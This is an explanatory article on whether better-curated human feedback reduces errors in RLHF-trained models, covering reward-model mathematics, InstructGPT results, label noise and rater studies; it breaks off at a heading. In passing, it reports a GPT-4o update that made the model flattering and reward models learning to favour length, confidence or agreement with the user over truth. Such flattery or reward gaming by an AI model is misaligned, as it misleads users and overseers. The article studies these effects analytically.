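# Human feedback quality and AI errors: whether better-curated feedback makes models more accurate

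## How human judgments enter the training of AI models

Human feedback means people's judgments of an AI model's answers, such as ratings, comparisons between answers, corrections, and a thumbs up or down. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these judgments to adjust how their models answer. A person who gives them is a rater, who may be a paid crowd worker, a domain expert or an ordinary user. One recorded judgment, such as "answer A is better", is a label. The best-known way of training on labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which spread through the industry after OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 and published the results in 2022.

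Models trained on human feedback still get facts wrong. A common proposal for reducing these errors is to improve the feedback by hiring better raters, giving them clearer instructions, and discarding bad labels. Whether this works depends a good deal on where in training the labels enter and how the training procedure uses them.

### Pretraining and imitation

Training starts with pretraining, which uses text that nobody has rated. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns probabilities to text. The model predicts the next token (a word or chunk of a word) from the tokens so far, and repeats this step to produce a whole answer. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives the actual next token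 a higher probability. The model gets most of its knowledge of the world from this stage. OpenAI's post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the later training of GPT-3 used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, and describes that training as mostly unlocking abilities GPT-3 already had.

A model that predicts web text well does not necessarily answer requests. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model continued with similar requests, such as to explain gravity or the big bang to a six-year-old. On a web page, a list of such requests is a likely continuation.

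So developers next use supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a sample of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them through the same next-token training as before. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the full paper on the GPT-3 work. Course slides from Stanford set out some of the method's limits. Written answers are expensive. A request for a story has no single right response to copy. The method also penalises all token-level mistakes alike, although some matter far more than others. For example, it treats writing "50 mg" instead of "5 mg" in a medical answer much like writing "perhaps" instead of "maybe".

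### Comparisons and the reward model

Judging answers is easier than writing them. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, gives this as one of the core reasons the method works. Raters therefore rank several answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters four to nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers yields six pairs to compare and ranking nine yields 36, so 33,000 prompts produced many more comparisons.

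Lambert points out that a comparison label can be good even if every answer being compared is wrong, because the label records only that one answer was better than another.

People cannot rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, a score. The Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired contests, connects scores to labels. It makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

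$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which the formula converts to a probability of about 0.69, meaning that 69 raters in 100 are predicted to pick A. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.37 if the rater picked A and 1.17 if the rater picked B. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the penalty. The strength of the adjustment to the gap between the scores is proportional to one minus that same probability, which is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 0.69 if the rater picked B.

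If A is the better answer and a tired rater clicks B, the wrong label shifts the scores more than twice as much as a correct one would have. It does little lasting harm as long as correct labels outnumber it. If seven raters in ten pick A, the gap settles near 0.85, where the formula gives 70%, and A stays ahead. Occasional mistakes narrow the gap, but a mistake that most raters share puts B ahead, and collecting more labels from the same people only makes the wrong order more certain.

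The predictions depend only on differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score does not change the predictions, so no value on the scale means "correct". Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written example answers averaged zero.

### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

The last stage of classic RLHF needs no new labels. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this loop 256,000 times on about 31,000 prompts, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the algorithm.

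A stand-in for human raters can give nonsense scores to answers far outside the range it was trained on. Training therefore subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of its imitation-trained starting point. Human ratings of the finished model were poor with the penalty switched off, when training could maximize the score freely, and also with the penalty at 100 times its usual strength, when the model could hardly change. The best setting was close to the weak end of the range.

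Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the later methods for using human judgments, trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the penalty, so the labels mean the same thing as they do in reward-model training.

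AI-written labels come from a second language model, which compares two answers and records which is better, often using a written list of principles. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use these labels to avoid the cost of collecting human ones. Human judgment then enters through the principles and the labelling model's training data.

A verifiable reward is a training score that comes from an automatic check instead of a person's opinion. Software compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or runs code against tests. It can also check some requests about form, such as a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g. This method works only where someone can write the check, and an answer key can be wrong.

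### The argument in six premises

The claim that better feedback makes models more accurate sounds like one claim. Written out, it needs at least six:

1. Training moves a model towards what feedback rewards.
2. Raters can tell right answers from wrong ones.
3. Curation removes wrong labels. (Curation covers choosing raters, writing their instructions, and filtering, correcting or weighting their labels before training.)
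4. Fewer wrong labels give fewer model errors.
5. The model learns correctness, and not what raters mistake for it.
6. The gain reaches questions nobody rated.

The conclusion may not follow even if most of these are true. For example, if raters regularly mistake confident wrong answers for right ones, a training procedure will produce confident wrong answers more often because it follows their labels faithfully.

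### What InstructGPT showed about premise 1

The first premise is the least disputed, and the work of Ouyang and colleagues is the natural place to test it. They trained GPT-3 models of three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, using the stages above, and OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT. The models are very old by 2026 standards, but the paper describes its raters more fully than most later papers do.

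OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates first flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers by overall quality, and the researchers compared these judgments with their own. Candidates then wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of 7. Candidates also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement for the flagging and the ranking and 6 out of 7 for the writing, but used their own judgment to make the final choice. The screening mainly tested sensitivity to offensive material. It tested whether candidates could catch false statements only if the ranking exercise happened to include some.

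The raters OpenAI chose agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, whom OpenAI did not screen and whose labels it did not train on, agreed 77.3% of the time. By this measure, screening did not make labels more consistent, though it was hardly designed to. Researchers on an earlier summarisation project agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a figure in the seventies may be roughly what tasks of this kind allow. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, since two raters can believe the same false claim. OpenAI had little chance to catch individual mistakes, because it had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each to save money.

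The reward model predicted the choices of raters whose labels it had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of raters left out of its training 69.6% of the time. This is about as accurate as one could hope, since the raters agreed with each other at a similar rate.

Training then made GPT-3's answers much more appealing to raters. They preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of the largest GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully built prompt with examples. They also preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The unscreened raters favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the particular preferences of the 40 people who trained it.

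Accuracy is a different matter from popularity. The paper measured invented content on what it terms closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, where anything in the answer that is missing from the source counts as made up. GPT-3 invented content in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. That halving is the result people usually quote in favour of human feedback. The January 2022 post from OpenAI also has figures for the model that went through imitation alone, and they complicate the story:

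| Measure (all model sizes combined) | GPT-3 | Imitation-trained | InstructGPT (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content, lower is better | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score, higher is better | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

InstructGPT, the RLHF model, had a hallucination rate of 17.2% in the post and 21% in the paper. Either figure is more than twice the rate for the model trained only to imitate written answers, yet raters preferred the RLHF model.

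This comparison doesn't establish that RLHF taught the model to make things up, because the imitation-trained model was not the exact starting point for reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues had trained it on the example answers 16 times, whereas the RLHF models began from a version that had seen them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. The length of the examples is another plausible explanation, though this is a guess. They were short, averaging 38 tokens where contractors had written both prompt and answer, and a model that copies short answers has less room to add anything.

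Results were the opposite on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Imitation brought no gain, while RLHF nearly doubled the score. Under the paper's automatic grading, the largest PPO-trained model, in a version without the pretraining text described below, gave true and informative answers 75% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-3. Two of the test's creators, Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, pointed out that the automatic measure overstated the gains. The paper described the improvement under human grading as small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than the GPT-3 of its size.

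OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data, and reversed the order only for the final evaluation. The reward model also received only rankings. Raters could tick a box for invented content, but the training penalty did not use it. A model trained this way should become much better liked, but more truthful only to the extent that raters preferred true answers, which is a fair description of the results in the table. I think the figures support premise 1, though in a form its advocates may not like.

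The influence of human feedback is clearest in one of InstructGPT's faults, its excessive hedging. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the size and density of the ball, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward epistemic humility. They suspected that raters had tended to reward hedging as a result, and that the reward model had learned this preference. They did not run an experiment to confirm this, but the explanation fits how the training works.

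Training also changed the model in ways that nobody had rewarded. On SQuADv2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3 out of 100 without worked examples, but only 43.7 after reinforcement learning. For the released InstructGPT, OpenAI mixed pretraining text back into the process, which raised the score to 59.9. So premise 1 holds for the qualities that raters compared, but other abilities can decline unless developers take separate steps to protect them.

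The study shows that feedback changes a model's behavior. It does not compare versions of InstructGPT trained on better or worse labels, so it does not show how much a given improvement in the feedback would change the error rate.

### The mix of signals in 2026

In 2022, the reward came entirely from human rankings, apart from the penalty for drift, but rankings are now one of several sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT's models first on ideal answers written by people or existing models, and then by reinforcement learning on many reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weights on the signals affect the result as much as the signals do, as OpenAI found in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model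 that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made the model markedly more flattering.

Verifiable rewards are now a standard part of training, and Lambert's March 2026 lecture covers them alongside RLHF. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models' preference data is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Human labels remain expensive. A smaller contract with a data supplier might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000, and teams expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality. Much of the other paid human work has shifted to writing prompts and to tasks at the limit of what models can do.

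Developers also use model-written material in the earliest stage of training. OpenAI's summary of the training content of GPT-6 Astra, published under the EU's AI Act, lists synthetic data alongside public, partner and human-generated text in a collection of more than 10 trillion tokens. Anthropic likewise names synthetic data among the sources for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Developers still use paid raters, and Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers. But human labels are now one training signal among several, so how much better labels change a model depends on their weight relative to the other signals.

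## What counts as an error and what counts as good feedback

A claim that better labels make a model more accurate needs a definition of accuracy, because the training method that best avoids one kind of mistake may not best avoid another. In the InstructGPT results, training by imitation did best at keeping to a supplied text, while RLHF did best on questions that invite common misconceptions.

### Four kinds of error

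Whether a model's answer is true is a separate question from whether it matches the model's training data or a document the user supplies. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two examples about the Olympics. In the first, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Games took place in Tokyo. The answer matches its training data, but by December 2024 it was false because Paris had since hosted the Games. In the second, a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. If the model replies "Paris", it gives the true location but fails to report what the document says.

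False claims about the world are usually called factuality errors, and departures from the source are called faithfulness errors. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines the two independently. The word "hallucination" blurs the distinction, and its meaning varies between authors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) applies it to plausible but false statements, which would include the Tokyo answer. Bang and colleagues reserve it for output that conflicts with the training data or the input, which excludes that answer. They draw this line because the remedies differ. Declining to answer when unsure makes a model invent less, but does not teach it who hosted the 2024 Games.

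A reasoning error is a wrong step between the facts and the conclusion. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) classifies breaks in an answer's logic as faithfulness errors, but they should be kept separate when judging feedback because faulty reasoning can still produce a correct answer. Suppose a train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes. A model converts this to an hour and 15 minutes, then makes a second mistake when adding and gives the correct arrival time, 11:05. Software that compares only the final answer with a key will reward both mistakes.

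Misplaced confidence is a mismatch between how sure an answer sounds and how likely it is to be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. All three gave specific but wrong expansions, one of them "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". *CalibraRL* (2026) reports that wrong answers come with widely varying levels of confidence, so confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether an answer is wrong. Asking again is sometimes more revealing. When OpenAI asked a chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong.

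Raters need different things to catch each type of error. A faithfulness error takes only the source and careful reading, but a factuality error takes outside knowledge, and a reasoning error may require redoing the work. Misplaced confidence may not be visible in a single answer. Answers given with 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten, so a rater needs a batch of them to judge whether that confidence is justified.

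### Error rate and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the error rate is the share it answers wrongly. The two can add up to less than 100% because a model can also abstain by saying it does not know.

Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on the other 30.

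| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right, out of all questions) | 60% | 55% |
| Error rate (wrong, out of all questions) | 40% | 15% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 40% | 21.4% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 33.3% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 20 | 40 |

A is more accurate than B but makes more than twice as many errors. It gives five more right answers and 25 more wrong ones, so if abstaining does no harm, A is better only where the benefit of a right answer is more than five times the harm of a wrong one. That may be true in a pub quiz, but hardly for drug doses. Rankings based on accuracy alone put A first regardless of the harm, which is why Kalai and colleagues argue that such rankings reward guessing.

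Real models differ in the same way. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The newer model's accuracy was slightly lower, but it made about a third as many errors. It was still wrong on more than half of the questions it attempted (26 of every 48), so its improvement came largely from answering less often.

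Abstaining can reduce hallucinations, but users who want information will not put up for long with a model that abstains too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about particular people, places and things, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched the reference descriptions 38.8% of the time. Llama's hallucination rate was 30% and Gemma's was 58.67%, because Llama declined more questions. GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93% of the whole test.

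Published "hallucination rates" often use another denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a factual test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, as in the fourth row of the table. The result can be much higher than the ordinary error rate. On the current version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has an accuracy of 79% and a net score (right minus wrong) of 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, because those 12 points are more than half of the 21 it does not get right. Versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate on the test, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%, a model with under two billion parameters, judging by its name. A small model that knows little can still score well on this measure if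 it usually admits when it doesn't know the answer.

Even "accuracy" has no fixed meaning. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a proper abstention as accurate, and one of its tests has 100 questions that the model should decline, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on that test. The answer key may also contain mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates an error rate of about 3% for the SimpleQA key. A gap of a point or two between two very good models may therefore reflect errors in the key more than a difference in the models' accuracy.

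The most useful measure for judging feedback is the model's error rate over all questions, reported with its abstention rate. Without the abstention rate, a curation method could get credit for reducing errors when the model has only become more reluctant to answer.

### Four properties of feedback

Labels can be good or bad in several ways as well:

- Accuracy: the label is true.
- Agreement: different raters give the same label.
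- Validity: the label measures what the instructions asked about.
- Coverage: the labelled questions include the hard ones, where the model is likely to fail.

Suppose a user in Britain asks how long to wait before reporting a missing relative to the police. The model replies, without hedging, that they must wait 24 hours. No such rule exists, though many people believe it does. Five raters all mark the answer correct.

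The raters here all agree and are all wrong, so comparing them with one another would not reveal the error. Comparing each rater's labels with their own earlier ones would not help much either, since someone who believes in the 24-hour rule today will probably still believe in it next week. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such self-consistency checks as an alternative to expert review. The checks can expose a rater who clicks at random, but not one who sincerely holds a false belief. To catch that error, someone has to compare the answer with an outside reference, in this case police advice.

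Liu and colleagues don't rely on experts because preference data often have no true label. Two people can reasonably prefer different answers without either being mistaken. A comparison label is true or false only if the instructions name a criterion, such as which answer contains fewer false statements. With such a criterion, a label can be accurate even when raters disagree. If four of the five raters had accepted the 24-hour rule and an expert had sided with the fifth, the recorded label would be true despite the split.

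Validity is harder to see in the data, because raters can give the same labels for different reasons. Suppose the instructions asked whether the answer was true. If the raters judged it by what they believed about the police, their labels are false but valid, since they were still judging its truth. If they approved it because it was short and sounded confident, their labels measured style and are not valid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may reward confidence in this way.

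The opposite combination, true labels that are not valid, may be more dangerous because it passes an expert check. A rater who always picks the longer answer will label a pair correctly whenever the longer answer is correct. An expert would find no errors in a batch of such pairs, but a reward model trained on it could learn to score answers by length. The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* notes that learned rewards often give more weight to length, or to agreement with the user, than to factual correctness. It attributes much of this to raters' knowledge gaps and biases, and proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how well each rater can be expected to judge.

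The missing-person question at least adds coverage, since the model gets it wrong. Deleting it from the dataset would make the labels more accurate but wouldn't correct the model's mistake. Similarly, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the comparisons may teach a model about format or when to refuse, but not subtle truthfulness.

There is a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that raters find two answers easier to tell apart the more they differ in quality. In one of their worked cases, raters label about 67.5% of pairs correctly. Doubling either the raters' sensitivity to quality or the spread in quality among the answers raises the figure to 77.8%. A developer who sees label accuracy rise by ten points therefore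 can't tell from that number alone whether the raters got better or the comparisons got easier.

### What a majority vote can fix

Collecting several labels per question and keeping the majority's choice is a common remedy for unreliable raters. It works well against random error, meaning mistakes that fall in no particular direction. Suppose each rater is right with probability $p$ and errs independently of the others. With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

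$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.343 for all three being right plus 0.441 for exactly two). With five such raters, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with enough of them it is almost never wrong.

If a shared misconception leaves each rater only 40% likely to be right on some question, the same formula gives the majority a 35.2% chance of being right with three raters, 31.7% with five, and about 2% with 101. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out this pattern for juries in the eighteenth century. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right when each voter is usually right, and less likely when each is usually wrong.

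Raters can fail to be independent as well. If five raters all copy the same colleague, they amount to one rater, and a majority of them is right 70% of the time instead of 83.7%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, estimate the loss for milder cases with a standard formula from survey statistics. Raters who work in clusters of size $n$, with a correlation $\rho$ between the judgments of people in the same cluster, carry as much information as their total number divided by

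$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters count as about 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation among the people who label data for RLHF. But many of them work for the same few suppliers under the same instructions, so a correlation of zero is implausible.

Correlation between raters makes an average less precise, while a shared bias shifts the average itself, even if every rater works alone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that distressed raters may come to favour emotionally validating answers. Their arithmetic applies to any shared bias. Suppose raters would otherwise split evenly between two answers, but a fifth of the labels come from people with a bias that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the first. The overall preference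 moves from 50% to 53%, and the reward model learns a score gap of 0.12 where there should be none.

Training against the reward model can enlarge this small difference. In an idealised version, a score gap multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by $e^{\text{gap}/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, a gap of 0.12 multiplies those odds by about 3.3.

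### What random flips do to a reward model

Where each comparison has only one label, as with most of InstructGPT's, there is no majority to take, and the reward model must average over mistakes by itself, across many similar pairs. In the simplest account of those mistakes, each label has the same chance $e$ of coming out reversed, whatever the question and whoever the rater. If a share $p$ of raters truly prefers answer A, the data will show A winning with probability

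$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

The first term counts labels for A that stay unchanged, and the second counts labels for B that flip to A. With a true preference for A of 0.90 and a flip rate of 0.2, the observed preference for A is 0.74.

A flip rate of 0.2 can result from inattention, without any deliberate errors. Liu and colleagues model a rater who judges some comparisons carefully and guesses at random on the others. Half the guesses are right by chance, so a rater who carefully judges 60% of the comparisons and guesses on the other 40% has a flip rate of 0.2.

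Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference of 0.90 for A over B corresponds to a score gap of 2.20, the natural logarithm of 0.90/0.10. If flipped labels lower the observed preference to 0.74, the gap shrinks to 1.05, less than half of what it should be. A still ranks above B at any flip rate below one half, because the observed preference stays above 50%, but at exactly one half every comparison looks like a tie.

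Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several candidates need only rank answers correctly. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty also uses the size of the gaps between scores, so compressing a gap weakens the push towards the better answer. Developers can offset some of this by lowering the penalty, but the compression is uneven. At a flip rate of 0.2, even a unanimous preference shows up as 80%, so no gap can exceed 1.39, however bad the losing answer is.

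Random flips also make data less informative. For two answers of nearly equal quality, a flip rate of 0.2 means it takes about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²) to find the better one with the same certainty. In experiments, random noise has generally slowed learning without misdirecting it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers trained reward models on 300,000 simulated comparisons, 33.6% of which had a different label from the noiseless version. The models followed the same overall trend as without noise, though a little less cleanly, and the researchers suspect that more samples would help the noise average out.

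*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which random labels replaced a growing share of the real ones. The reward model picked the better answer in 80.4% of benchmark comparisons when a quarter of its training labels were random, 75.7% when half were, and 72.2% when three quarters were. It fell to 53.2%, about the same as guessing, only when all the labels were random. Accuracy fell most on hard chat questions and reasoning, where one would most want good labels to help.

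Labels alone may not show whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), which uses the same flip model, notes that data can identify the flip rate only if it is below one half. Under the model's formula, a true preference of 0.90 with a flip rate of 0.2 produces an observed 0.74, and so does a true preference of 0.10 with a flip rate of 0.8. An analyst therefore has to assume from the start that raters are usually right.

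### When the chance of a mistake depends on the question

The reassuring result about order assumes that flips are independent and equally likely on every question. The second assumption is less plausible, because raters seldom get the capital of France wrong but may usually get the 24-hour rule wrong.

Rating errors do little harm when they fall mainly on pairs of answers that are almost equal in quality, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) treats this pattern as more realistic than uniform noise. Sun and colleagues also allow raters' accuracy to vary from pair to pair, but they assume it never drops below 50%, so their guarantee does not cover questions on which most raters are wrong.

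Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give each question $x$ its own error probability, $\rho(x)$. The average training penalty on that question then splits in two:

$$(1-\rho(x)) \times \text{penalty against the true label} \;+\; \rho(x) \times \text{penalty against wrong labels}$$

Once $\rho(x)$ passes one half, the wrong labels carry more weight than the true one, and a model that fits its data well will learn the mistake. An overall noise figure can hide this completely. (Pan and colleagues' own estimates for public datasets run from under 2% to almost 48%.)

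Suppose a dataset has 80 easy questions, on which each rater is right 95% of the time, and 20 hard ones, on which a common misconception lowers this to 40%. The average label is right 84% of the time. Using the majority answer of five raters raises accuracy on the easy questions to 99.9% but lowers it on the hard ones to 31.7%. Overall accuracy still rises to 86.3%, so a project manager who looked only at that figure would conclude that paying for the extra ratings had worked.

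The reward model does no better on the hard questions. With a flip rate of 0.6, the earlier formula turns a true preference of 0.90 for the correct answer into an observed 0.42. The score gap goes from 2.20 to −0.32, so the false answer scores higher. Correcting for the dataset's average flip rate of 0.16 would not help, because the correction widens the gaps between scores without changing which answer scores higher.

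Errors can also depend on a feature of the answers, such as their length or tone, and then even a minority of wrong labels can mislead the model about what raters value. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) simulated this in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, using a simple preference model that represents what raters truly want as a direction in space. They measured the angle between that direction and the learned one, averaging over flip rates from 10% to 40%. Ordinary training gave an angle of 22 degrees when labels were flipped at random and 34 degrees when the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, compared with about 9 degrees when the labels were correct. Their own method, which gives less weight to labels it finds suspicious, gave 32 degrees on the feature-dependent flips, the smallest angle of the correction methods they tried.

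## Whether raters can tell when an answer is wrong

Premise 2 is that raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. Scattered mistakes by raters do little harm, so the premise fails mainly when most raters miss the same error, or when they forgive errors in one kind of answer and punish them in another. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran two experiments directly relevant to this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*.

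### What an overall score leaves out

The researchers listed ten types of error that a chatbot should avoid in any task. An answer can be harmful, ungrammatical or outside a chatbot's scope (for example, by offering to make a phone call). It can repeat itself, refuse a reasonable request, ignore formatting instructions or go off topic. It can also state something false, contradict itself or misreport information in the user's request. The researchers call this last error inconsistency.

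The researchers recruited crowd workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and accepted only native English speakers with a 100% approval rating for earlier work. One group marked whether each answer contained each type of error. Another group scored the same answers overall from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and replies to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written reference texts.

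Hosking and colleagues then used a Lasso regression to predict the overall scores from the error marks. This method gives each type of error a weight, the number of points it takes off the score, and sets the weight to zero if that type adds little to the prediction. Six of the ten types had nonzero weights. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. The types with zero weight each occurred in under 1% of answers, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to errors such as harmful content.

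The low weight on facts may mean that the people giving overall scores didn't care much about accuracy. It may also mean that the people marking errors marked the wrong answers, so their marks would predict the scores poorly even if the scorers cared a lot about accuracy. The regression can't distinguish these explanations because it relies on the crowd's own error marks.

Inattention is not a good explanation. When the researchers slipped in answers that belonged to a different prompt, raters scored them below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But the same test exposed a halo effect. Raters seem to have decided that an answer was bad and then found faults to match. They marked more factual errors in the misplaced answers, even though moving an answer to another prompt does not make its facts any worse and raters had been told to judge facts regardless of the request.

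Seeing the list of errors also changed people's judgments. When people who had marked errors gave overall scores, their scores followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. A developer who wants accuracy to count could therefore benefit from asking raters about it first, though this would help only with the errors they notice.

### Confident answers and missed errors

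In the other experiment, hidden instructions changed the tone of the models' answers. One told the model to respond in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way, as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. Another told it to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic well. A third asked for very simple language, and a fourth for very complex language. Separate groups of crowd workers again marked errors and gave overall scores, this time for 1,500 answers, and a third group rated how assertive and complex each answer was.

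Changing a model's tone might also change how many mistakes it actually makes, so the three researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The table compares their results for factual errors with the crowd's. It excludes refusals because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

| Instruction on tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers | Smallest share of faulty answers the crowd can have missed |
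|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If the researchers were right that 20.3% of ordinary answers contained a factual error, the crowd, which marked only 4.3%, caught at most about a fifth of them. The true miss rate is higher if some of the crowd's marks were false alarms. The share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct is their false positive rate, and for the assertive answers it was at least nine in ten.

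The crowd also rated the assertive answers most accurate and the cautious ones least accurate, whereas the researchers found the opposite. The researchers noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. A reward model trained on the crowd's ratings would learn to give low scores to the most reliable answers.

Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern was similar for inconsistency, which raters could check against the source on the screen. The crowd marked inconsistency in 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers marked it in 19.3%. For cautious answers, the figures were much closer, at 8.5% and 14.6%.

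Raters may also have missed errors because they had little time. The crowd workers were supposed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. That included reading the prompt, sometimes a whole news article, and checking both answers for seven types of error (the researchers had dropped the three rarest). The experiment may therefore reflect hurry more than an inability to spot errors. The reason raters missed errors makes no difference to a model trained on their labels, but it matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for more time, hire experts, or give raters an AI tool that points out likely errors.

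The 300 examples were spread over five styles of prompt, or about 60 each, so the rates of 20.3% and 24.6% represent roughly 12 and 14 faulty answers. That difference is too small to show that an assertive tone made the models less accurate. The gap between the crowd's ratings and the researchers' is far too wide to be due to chance for the ordinary and assertive answers, but it could be due to chance for the cautious ones. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their own ratings as not strictly unbiased.

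More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores. The correlation was 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and for complexity it was 0.53. Hosking and colleagues say it is hard to tell which causes which, because a good answer may strike people as assertive simply because it is good. But the researchers set the tone themselves when they gave the cautious instruction, and it produced the worst-rated answers of all, which suggests that tone does affect ratings. Some of that penalty probably came from the extra refusals.

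### Evidence since 2023

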